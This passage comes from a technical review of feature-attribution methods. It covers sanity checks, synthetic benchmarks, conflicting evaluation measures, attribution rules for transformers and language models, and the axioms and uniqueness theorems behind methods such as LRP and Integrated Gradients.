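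Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a heatmap of pure noise passes these checks easily, since it has no structure to preserve. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and neurons there with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure.

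Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One version averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. Another drops the comparison and measures whether the heatmap becomes more complex after all the weights are randomized.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the heatmaps. It describes the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between the distributions before and after randomisation. Randomising a single layer changed the calculation greatly, but the heatmaps could still look alike. On VGG-16, heatmaps from LRP's ε rule kept a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after full randomisation. The paper accepts that this is still a failure of the heatmap. Users see only the scores, so a change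 in the underlying calculation doesn't help them.

Tan proposes a gentler test in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (2025). The test switches off random groups of weights and checks whether the groups that most affect the prediction also most affect the heatmap. A second version does the same with regions of the image. Both versions measure changes in the heatmap by rank correlation, so reversing the sign of every score a method produces would not change its result.

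None of these randomisation tests checks the three properties directly. Their main use is to catch methods such as Guided Backpropagation.

### Tests built around one axiom

Quantus, an open-source library of evaluation measures, makes completeness and input invariance easy to check. The table of infidelity scores above shows that α1β0 and even the planted scores pass the completeness check. Only the input invariance check tests the property about zero-valued features, and for IG the result again depends on the baseline.

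Other tests construct a case in which part of the answer is known. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), kept a trained network fixed and optimised small patches on an image of random noise until each patch had the desired effect on the output. They ran four tests:

- One patch raises the score of a class, and another has no effect on it. The second patch should get no credit.
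- Two patches each support a different class. The heatmap should move from one patch to the other when the class changes.
- A single patch supports one class and doesn't affect another. The heatmaps for the two classes should differ.
- Either of two patches is enough to produce the full output, as with the saturated functions discussed earlier. They should get equal credit.

Lower values are better in the first three columns, and higher values in the last.

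| Method | Patch without effect | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| IG | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

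Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, so when either patch alone is enough, it keeps one and drops the other. Guided Backpropagation did best at giving the patches equal credit, but this is probably because it highlights everything, including the patch that has no effect.

The first test is less strict than it looks, because removing the supposedly irrelevant patch still changed the output by about 7 per cent on average. The patch is also irrelevant only in comparison with the noise image, whereas IG with a black baseline measures effects relative to a black image. Nonzero scores inside the patch aren't errors if they cancel, because pixels with opposing effects can leave the patch with no overall effect. For x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), for example, the correct scores are 1 and −1.

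*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) describes a test, DiFull, in which some pixels are known to have no influence on a given output. The test arranges four photographs in a grid, passes each one through the network separately and gives each its own output. Each output is disconnected from the other three photographs, so any nonzero score they receive for it is wrong. The gradient, Input×Gradient and IG were almost perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. GradCAM did worse, highlighting both photographs when the same class appeared twice in the grid.

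The order was reversed with an ordinary network that processes the whole grid at once. GradCAM mostly highlighted the correct photograph, while the gradient-based methods placed their positive scores almost at random. Much of this gap arises because GradCAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, while the other methods explain all of it. IG and Input×Gradient did about as well as GradCAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at that same layer. This difference in depth probably also explains part of GradCAM's success with the generated patches. Khakzar and colleagues found that a variant, GradCAM++, assigned much more attribution to the irrelevant patch when they applied it to earlier layers.

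Rao and colleagues also blurred the finished heatmaps. On VGG-11, the Input×Gradient scores looked like noise at first, but after strong blurring the positive scores gathered on the correct photograph and the negative ones on the others. The signs were therefore right on average over a region, though unreliable for single pixels. Blurring didn't help Input×Gradient on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres the inputs to the next layer around zero, which makes the sign of each input times its weight nearly random and moves the information about direction into the biases. Blurring still helped IG on ResNet-18.

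DiFull can detect scores on parts of the input that can't affect the output, but it can't check scores inside the correct photograph. A heatmap confined to that photograph passes even if it is noisy or has the wrong signs.

Two other benchmarks allow more detailed tests. *FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, uses computer-drawn birds whose beak, wings and other parts can be removed cleanly, so researchers can compare each part's score with the effect of removing it. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with small models that behave in known ways, such as having features that cancel each other or outputs that jump. These models allow precise tests of sign, but they don't show how much noise a method produces in a deep network.

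### Where the measures disagree

In the largest of these comparisons, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues applied 17 methods and 20 measures to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. The table gives average ranks on images for some of the methods, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. Faithfulness covers 11 measures, including deletion, insertion and infidelity, and stability covers 6.

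| Method | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Input×Gradient | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| IG | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| GradCAM | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Gradient | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 11.2 |

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a starting point, especially when it is hard to choose a single baseline.

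The measures often disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. IG ranked first on deletion but thirteenth on another faithfulness measure. Guided Backpropagation ranked first on two of these measures, third on infidelity and last on a removal test that Rong and colleagues designed to hide the outline of the deleted area. For Input×Gradient, the ranks from different measures agreed significantly better than random ranks in only about a quarter of the cases. Agreement was much better for Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for large image regions, but mainly because most measures ranked it near the bottom.

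More recent results also conflict. Guided Backpropagation ranked first on faithfulness correlation in Klein and colleagues' comparison, but Kavak and Wachinger measured a correlation of almost exactly zero for it. They tested 15 methods on three sets of photographs with two networks. The last column of the table gives the similarity between heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, where lower is better.

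| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Top pixel on the object | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation (one network only) | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 84% | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 69% | 0.62 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 77% | 0.48 |
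| Expected Gaussian IG, 1 baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 81% | 0.53 |
| Expected Gaussian IG, 16 baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 85% | 0.40 |

Guided Backpropagation had a better deletion score than IG and put its top pixel on the object more often, although its heatmaps were nearly identical for different classes. Anyone who used only deletion and a localisation test like that of Kohlbrenner and colleagues would prefer Guided Backpropagation to IG. The similarity between classes, shown in the last column, is also an imperfect measure, because random noise would give a low similarity and related classes should share some evidence.

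Expected Gaussian IG came first on seven of the nine measures in the study. But its faithfulness correlation was only 0.21, so even the best method's scores explained little of how the output changed when random sets of pixels were removed.

Kavak and Wachinger also show how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a method for an improvement. Several recent versions of IG use an image generator to create both a new baseline and a curved path to the image, and their papers report large gains over IG with a black baseline. When Kavak and Wachinger kept the baselines from one such generator but straightened the paths, the results improved in 33 of 48 comparisons and got worse in 3. With a second generator, 10 improved and 13 got worse. The curved paths therefore had no consistent benefit. Giving each image a baseline made for a different image even improved the deletion score in all 12 settings.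 Most of the gain seems to come from no longer using a black baseline.

A method's results also depend on its settings. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned a new variant of LRP's αβ rule on a vision transformer. With the settings that best localised the object, 71 per cent of the attribution fell on it, against 64 per cent for the best existing method. With the default settings, only 51 per cent did, but the variant was the most stable method in the comparison, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.17, against 0.73 when tuned for localisation. Existing LRP rules did better than either version at pixel flipping, although LRP had ranked fourteenth of 17 on that test in Klein and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different images and different LRP settings, so a rank for "LRP" is weak evidence about any particular choice of rules.

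## Do the same problems appear in transformers and language models?

The results so far come mostly from image classifiers built from convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs. Language models are transformers, as are many newer image classifiers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers pass information between tokens, and its normalisation layers keep the numbers at a standard scale. Input×Gradient loses completeness with either kind of layer, even in a model without biases.

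### Why Input×Gradient loses completeness

For each token j, an attention head computes a weighted average over all the tokens:

yⱼ = p₁ⱼ·x₁ + p₂ⱼ·x₂ + …

An attention head outputs a weighted average of values, which are linear transformations of the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over scores that measure how well a "key" computed from token i matches a "query" computed from token j. A token therefore affects the output both through its value and through the weights.

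Input×Gradient counts the effects of both the attention weight and the value it multiplies in full. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2, but the method assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so the scores sum to 4. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive the error for a whole attention head. Under a simplifying assumption, the error depends on the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens. This covariance is unlikely to be zero because the model computes the scores from the tokens. Some heads therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

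Normalisation causes a larger error. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square. Input×Gradient is complete in a ReLU network without biases because the output scales with the input. But the output of a normalisation layer doesn't change when its input doubles, so Input×Gradient for that layer sums to almost zero.

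For example, the root mean square of (1, 7) is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 1.4). The second output, 1.4, can be explained in three ways:

| Method | Score of the 1 | Score of the 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | −0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient with the divisor held constant | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Adding the inputs one at a time, averaged over both orders | −0.007 | 1.407 | 1.4 |

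Input×Gradient gets the signs right here, but the score of the 7 is about 50 times too small.

To fix this, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers as constants during the backward pass. They evaluated the method with an insertion test that started from a sentence of placeholder tokens. On a set of film reviews, the average probability of the correct class was 0.847 for Input×Gradient and 0.908 with both changes. Holding only the divisors constant gave 0.907, so nearly all the improvement came from the change to the normalisation layers.

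### How AttnLRP passes relevance through attention

If the attention weights are constants, the queries and keys get no relevance, so the heatmap can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend LRP to these parts of the model with the following rules:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | ε rule, or the γ rule in vision transformers |
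| Activation function | All the relevance goes to its one input |
| Attention weights times values | Shared in proportion to each product, then half to the weight and half to the value |
| Softmax | Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′) |
| Division in a normalisation layer | Relevance passes through unchanged |

In the softmax rule, xᵢ is a matching score, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ′ is the relevance of that weight.

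Halving restores completeness, and the weight and the value in the example above now get 1 each. These are their Shapley values with a zero baseline, because the product is zero if either factor is missing. With more than two factors, however, the result depends on how the software groups them. Multiplying three numbers in one step gives each a third of the relevance, while multiplying two of them first gives those two a quarter each and the other a half.

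The softmax rule is designed to satisfy completeness only partly. When every matching score is zero, softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part of the output as a bias that absorbs relevance. Some earlier versions of LRP enforced completeness by passing that relevance to the inputs, including inputs equal to zero, which made the next step divide by zero. In an example with the language model Llama 2, the scores reached 10¹⁵, compared with a range of −4 to 4 for AttnLRP. Giving zero-valued neurons no relevance keeps the calculation stable.

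It also makes the softmax rule fail the shift test. The matching scores (1, 0) and (0, −1) produce the same attention weights, 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the rule returns (0.27, 0) for the first pair of scores and (0, 0.27) for the second pair. Adding the same vector to every key would cause such a shift without changing the model's output.

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods with the same two-way removal test as Miglani and colleagues, using zeros as the replacement value. Higher scores on this test are better. They also asked the language model Mixtral questions about a text and checked whether the token with the highest attribution score was part of the answer.

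| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 0.18 | 56% |
| IG | 1.54 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 9.79 | 91% |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 7.85 | 50% |
| The same with the γ rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
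| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 | 96% |

Gradient-weighted attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and keeps only positive evidence. It still came second on the Wikipedia test, so a high rank there is little evidence that a method gets signs right.

For the vision transformer, most of the improvement came from the γ rule, which suppresses noise. The new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues saw strong gradient noise in vision transformers but none in language models, and suggest that this may be because text is discrete. It may also be because a token's score is usually a sum over all the numbers in its embedding, so noise in individual numbers can average out. The low scores of Input×Gradient on Llama 2 don't prove that its gradients are noisy, because the normalisation layers would distort them anyway.

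### Later objections and extensions

Several later papers question or extend these rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares AttnLRP's halving and softmax rules with the version that holds attention weights constant. Its benchmark is leave-one-out, which removes one part of the input at a time. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers neglects the position encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position in the text.

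According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks and neglected the activation functions elsewhere. Anyone comparing other methods with those versions may therefore attribute improvements to the attention rules when they come from other layers.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) deals with the practical problem of having to write new rules for every new type of layer. It instead defines rules for basic tensor operations and applies them to the graph of operations that training libraries already record.

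### Estimating the effect of an internal activation

Activation patching is a way to find which internal components of a language model produce a behaviour. It runs the model on two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". It then repeats the first run with one activation replaced by its value from the second, and records how much the output changes. Each activation needs its own run, so testing every neuron activation in a model with 70 billion parameters would take 2.7 billion runs for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

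Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the activation on the first prompt, a′ its value on the second and L the measured output. This is Input×Gradient with a nonzero baseline and the opposite sign, since it measures the change towards the baseline. An activation of zero can therefore get credit if its value on the other prompt is not zero.

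Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways the estimate misses important components. One occurs when attention is saturated. With two tokens, the attention weight on the first is a sigmoid of the difference between their matching scores. If patching a key changes this difference from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.02.

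The solution is to recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Like DeepLIFT, this replaces a misleading derivative with an actual difference. It takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other problem is cancellation, in which a component's indirect effect through later layers counteracts its direct effect on the output. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

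To reduce this problem, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In one test, they examined the three worst misses that this method corrected. Two of the neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its miss must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between several indirect effects.

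The improved method, AtP*, found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives in most tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Recomputing attention brought most of the improvement for queries and keys. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of blocking layers, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt. The tests covered only the ranking by absolute effect, so they don't show whether the signs or sizes are right.

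### What replacing the gradient with LRP achieved

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a coefficient from LRP. It holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, as Ali and colleagues do, and uses special rules for activation functions and for layers that multiply two signals.

They tested this on sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". They compared the estimates with activation patching results across 100 prompt pairs and eight models. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation for the outputs of the MLP blocks, the fully connected parts of each layer, rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. One reason may be that holding attention weights constant hides the effect of any component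 that works by changing where a later head attends.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that ordinary attribution patching fails because gradients are noisy. But RelP also changes how relevance passes through normalisation layers, which distort gradients even without noise. Changing one rule at a time would show how much each contributes. The tests also compared RelP only with the original attribution patching, not with AtP*.

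In a second experiment, they looked for the internal features that make a small model match verbs to their subjects. RelP did about as well as IG with 10 steps, with much less computation.

RelP and IG can agree with activation patching on one task and still find different components on others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used RelP and a version of attribution patching with IG to find circuits, the small sets of components responsible for a task. Across six tasks and five models, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores averaged 0.36. The overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was 0.23. The IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did.

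### Three new versions of the zero-input problem

A common baseline for text is an embedding of all zeros. It doesn't correspond to any word, and zero has no special meaning for a single number in an embedding. It also works badly with normalisation. If IG scales an embedding up from zero, the output of an RMSNorm layer that receives it jumps almost immediately to its final value and then stays flat, so a sum over 20 points can miss the jump. A placeholder token or another real word is easier to interpret as a baseline. For example, comparing "Barcelona" with "Beijing" can help identify which parts of the model distinguish the two cities.

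For internal components, the corresponding choice is between setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers rely on this value. Setting it to zero may ruin the prediction even though the component carries no information about the prompt, while setting it to its average changes nothing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeroing was so disruptive that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead chooses the constant that harms the model's performance least. The choice doesn't always matter, as Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zeros and with averages.

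The problem is most severe for features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, and Input×Gradient gives it no credit. Kramár and colleagues point out that this saves work, because most features can be skipped. But neither method can show that a feature's inactivity affected the output, as when a model judges a review to be positive partly because a feature for negation is inactive.

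### Do SHAP scores for learned features match their effects?

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions for such features in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder split the activations of one layer into 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One was a logistic regression, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features.

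They computed SHAP, IG and Input×Gradient scores for the probes, with average activations as the baseline. About 87 per cent of the activations were zero, so a zero baseline would have left most of them without a score. They then increased or removed single features in GPT-2 itself and recorded the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

The scores predicted importance poorly. Across the 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the effect was 0.26 for the logistic regression and 0.28 for the neural network. Both correlations were statistically significant, but in ten random samples of 20 features, none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For the neural network, the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore weak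 evidence that their scores describe the language model correctly.

The study tests whether explaining a probe is a good way to explain the language model, so a mismatch between SHAP and GPT-2 doesn't show that SHAP fails as an attribution method. SHAP gives the exact contributions to the logistic regression probe's output. A mismatch can arise only because the probe uses the features differently from GPT-2 or because the intervention measures something different from SHAP.

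Direction gave a different result. Averaged SHAP scores did not predict whether increasing a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful", with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16. The weights of the logistic regression did better, at 0.41. The formula for the averaged scores explains much of this:

average score of feature j = wⱼ · (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the baseline sentences)

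Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in brackets is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The weight wⱼ doesn't have this problem. It is also a sensitivity, which is what an experiment measures when it increases a feature by a fixed amount.

Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. At first, they also seemed much better at ranking importance, but mainly because they reflected which features were active. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only active features, the advantage for importance disappeared, while the advantage for direction remained:

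| Probe | Scores | Correlation with importance | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | single sentence | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Logistic regression | averaged | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | single sentence | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neural network | averaged | 0.37 | −0.44 |

They conclude that a method can rank importance well and still get directions wrong, so researchers should test the two separately. This is sound advice, but the single-sentence scores were only slightly better than chance on direction. Most of the gap comes from the negative correlations of the averaged scores. The test used one set of averaged scores per probe for all 100 sentences, so an unlucky sample could have produced the same error in every sentence.

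The researchers also edited sentences to add or remove a sentiment word and checked whether the scores identified the features that changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. They infer that attribution detects the presence of a feature's influence better than its absence. However, additions appended a whole clause, such as "it was wonderful", while deletions removed a single word. Averaged scores, which don't depend on the sentence, showed the same gap (0.79 and 0.51), so this difference between the edits probably explains part of the gap.

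### Which properties have researchers tested on large language models?

None of these studies tests all three properties on a large language model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues came closest to testing sign, in a comparison that used signed effects and included a model with 7 billion parameters. But the comparison covers internal components on one simple task, and a few large effects can dominate the correlation. The tests of AttnLRP on Llama 2 and Mixtral depend on the order of the scores or the position of the highest one, and the tests of AtP* ignore sign. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested direction explicitly, but on a small model and through a probe.

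The evidence on noise is indirect. Achtibat and colleagues judged by eye that heatmaps for language models were clean, and the results for RelP don't separate noise from the effects of normalisation. A direct test would measure how much attribution scores change when a prompt changes slightly but the model's computation stays nearly the same.

For zero-valued features, researchers have compared replacing components with zeros and replacing them with averages, which tests the intervention rather than the attribution method. None of these studies included the shift test of Kindermans and colleagues on a language model. The test would be easy to run, for example by adding the same vector to every key in an attention head and checking whether the heatmap changes.

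## Are these properties axioms, and can one method satisfy them all?

An axiom for attribution methods is a requirement that covers every network and every input. A proof can show that a method meets it, and a single counterexample can show that it doesn't. Completeness, the first sensitivity axiom and input invariance are of this kind. Five other axioms matter for comparing the methods discussed so far:

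| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No credit for unused features | If changing xᵢ never changes f, whatever the other features are, then Rᵢ = 0 |
| Implementation invariance | If two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions |
| Linearity | If f = a·g + b·h, each feature's score for f is a times its score for g plus b times its score for h |
| Symmetry | If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f, and the two features have equal values in the input and in the baseline, then Rᵢ = Rⱼ |
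| Continuity | As one input approaches another, its attributions approach the other's attributions |

An unused feature is not the same as a zero-valued one, which may still affect the output.

The exact wording of the axioms matters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that slightly stronger versions contradict the other axioms. If symmetry required equal scores even for features with different values, x₁ and x₂ would need equal scores for the function x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1), although they contribute 2 and 1. If the scores had to sum to f(x) without any baseline, they would have to sum to 5 for a network that always outputs 5, but that network uses none of its features, so they all score 0. LRP avoids this contradiction by letting the biases absorb relevance.

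### How the three properties relate to the axioms

Completeness alone doesn't guarantee correct signs. On the two-input network, the α1β0 scores of (1, 1) sum to the output of 2, although x₂ lowered it. Adding linearity and the axiom about unused features guarantees correct signs here, provided the scores depend only on the function. For nonnegative inputs, the network computes 3x₁ − x₂. The function 3x₁ doesn't use x₂, so at (1, 1) x₂ must get 0 and, by completeness, x₁ must get 3. Similarly, for the function −x₂, x₁ must get 0 and x₂ must get −1. By linearity, the network's scores are the sum of these, so they must be (3, −1). The α1β0 rule isn't linear, because it gives (1, 1) for f and (0, −2) for −f, where linearity requires (−1, −1).

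When features interact, even these axioms don't determine the signs. Take f = x₁ − 2·x₁·x₂, which is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and −1 at the input (1, 1). Suppose a method changes the features from baseline to input one at a time and scores each by the resulting change in f. Changing x₁ first gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −2, while changing x₂ first gives x₂ a score of 0 and x₁ a score of −1. The method satisfies all the axioms used above if it always uses the same order, but the sign of x₁'s score depends on which order that is. Integrated Gradients (IG) and Shapley values both give x₁ a score of 0.

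Continuity rules out sudden jumps in a heatmap. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that scores from the z rule can jump when a ReLU switches on, while those from α1β0 stay continuous there. Scores from every LRP rule can jump when a different value becomes the maximum in a max-pooling layer. On VGG-16, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input changed the z-rule map by 1.5 per cent and the maps from other rules by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent.

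But a continuous heatmap can still be erratic. On the rippled function, the gradient moves continuously from (11, −9) to (−9, 11) when x₁ − x₂ changes by about 0.003. A stricter axiom, Lipschitz stability, limits the change in the scores to at most L times the change in the input. This gradient satisfies that axiom too, with L = 20,000. To exclude it, someone has to choose a maximum L.

A method with a fixed zero baseline can't satisfy both completeness and input invariance. Complete scores for the two-input network at (1, 1) sum to 2. After the shift described earlier, the same input becomes (0, 0), which coincides with the baseline, so complete scores must sum to 0 and can't stay the same, as input invariance requires them to. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) uses an axiom that avoids this conflict by converting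 the baseline along with the input. Under this axiom, affine scale invariance, replacing xᵢ by c·xᵢ + d in both the input and the baseline, and adjusting the network to match, must leave the scores unchanged. This covers changes of unit from Celsius to kelvins and from hectopascals to pascals. IG satisfies the axiom, but the gradient and Input×Gradient don't.

The three properties of 2022 are less exact than any of these axioms. For example, the γ rule of LRP moves from the z rule towards α1β0 as γ grows. By the 2022 verdicts, the method separates signs at γ = 0 but doesn't withstand noisy gradients, while at very large γ it withstands them but no longer separates signs. The definitions don't specify the value of γ at which either verdict should change, so someone has to judge how much noise is too much and how much opposing evidence a heatmap may miss.

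It is easier to check whether a method can give a nonzero score to a zero-valued feature, because the answer usually follows from the formula. But this property is weak, since even a method that returned random numbers would have it. With a zero baseline, it also contradicts the missingness requirement that a feature equal to its baseline value must score zero. The three properties are best treated as practical goals for choosing a method.

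### Two networks with the same function and different heatmaps

Composite LRP, which did best on the frames, breaks implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy this axiom because of the chain rule, as Sundararajan and colleagues explain. A derivative computed through intermediate steps equals the derivative computed directly, so the choice of steps makes no difference. DeepLIFT and LRP use ratios of finite amounts instead, and these can depend on the steps. Consider two networks:

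f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g have equal outputs for every input, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

The α1β0 rule can credit a feature that the network ignores. If we add a third input, x₃ = 1, to the two-input network, along with two hidden neurons that each copy it and have output weights of 6 and −6, the copies cancel and the function doesn't change. But α1β0 counts only positive amounts, which are now 6 from h₁ and 6 from one copy of x₃, so the scores for (x₁, x₂, x₃) become (0.5, 0.5, 1). With weights of 594 and −594, x₁ and x₂ score only 0.01 each.

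*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same trick to the DiFull test, in which some photographs in a grid can't affect a given output. Adding a layer whose contributions cancel leaves the outputs unchanged but moves nearly all the α1β0 relevance to the photographs that can't affect the output.

The trick fails against composite LRP near the output, where the 6 and the −6 cancel under the z rule, but it works in the layers that use α1β0. If the copies feed h₁ instead, with weights of 2 and −2, composite LRP gives (1.5, −2.5, 3) rather than the correct (3, −1, 0).

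The version with a flat rule, which was the only method to pass all three tests in 2022, depends on an even smaller detail, which is what counts as a connection. In the two-input network, only x₂ feeds h₂, but a programmer might store the layer as a full grid of weights, with a 0 for the connection from x₁ to h₂. If that 0 counts as a connection, x₁ gets half of h₂'s −4, and the scores change from (3, −1) to (1, 1).

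The same difficulty affects any scheme that assigns rules by layer type. A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat, so the function it computes doesn't determine whether composite LRP should use the z rule or α1β0.

LRP for transformers also breaks the axiom. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* points out that LRP's scores for a product of three inputs depend on which two the network multiplies first.

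*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) notes that such differences also arise in ordinary networks. A convolution and the batch normalisation that follows it are both linear, so a programmer can merge them into one step, but LRP may give different scores before and after the merge. Canonization rewrites the network in a standard form before applying LRP. This removes common differences between implementations, but it can't cover every pair of networks that compute the same function.

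One can defend LRP by arguing that users want to know how a particular network reached its output, and that two networks may reach the same output in different ways. This argument is good for the scores of internal neurons but weaker for those of input features, because a feature that can't affect the output has contributed nothing, whatever the network does with it internally.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

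Axioms can also narrow the choice of method, sometimes to a single one. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG, which follows a straight path, is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Other researchers later found counterexamples. Symmetry restricts a method only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a path that is straight in those cases can curve in all others without breaking the axiom.

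Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding axioms. They start from the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, no credit for unused features and a sign requirement. Under the sign requirement, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline to their input values. Every method that meets these four requirements for smooth functions is a weighted average of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. IG uses one such path, while Shapley values average over one path for each order of the features.

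Several sets of further axioms leave only IG:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single path that never turns back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods whose scores depend only on the function, input and baseline | Completeness, linearity, the sign requirement, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| The same, for smooth functions | Completeness, linearity, no credit for unused features, symmetric monotonicity |

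Symmetric monotonicity compares two features, possibly in different networks. If the derivative for one is never larger than the derivative for the other, its score per unit of change must not be larger either.

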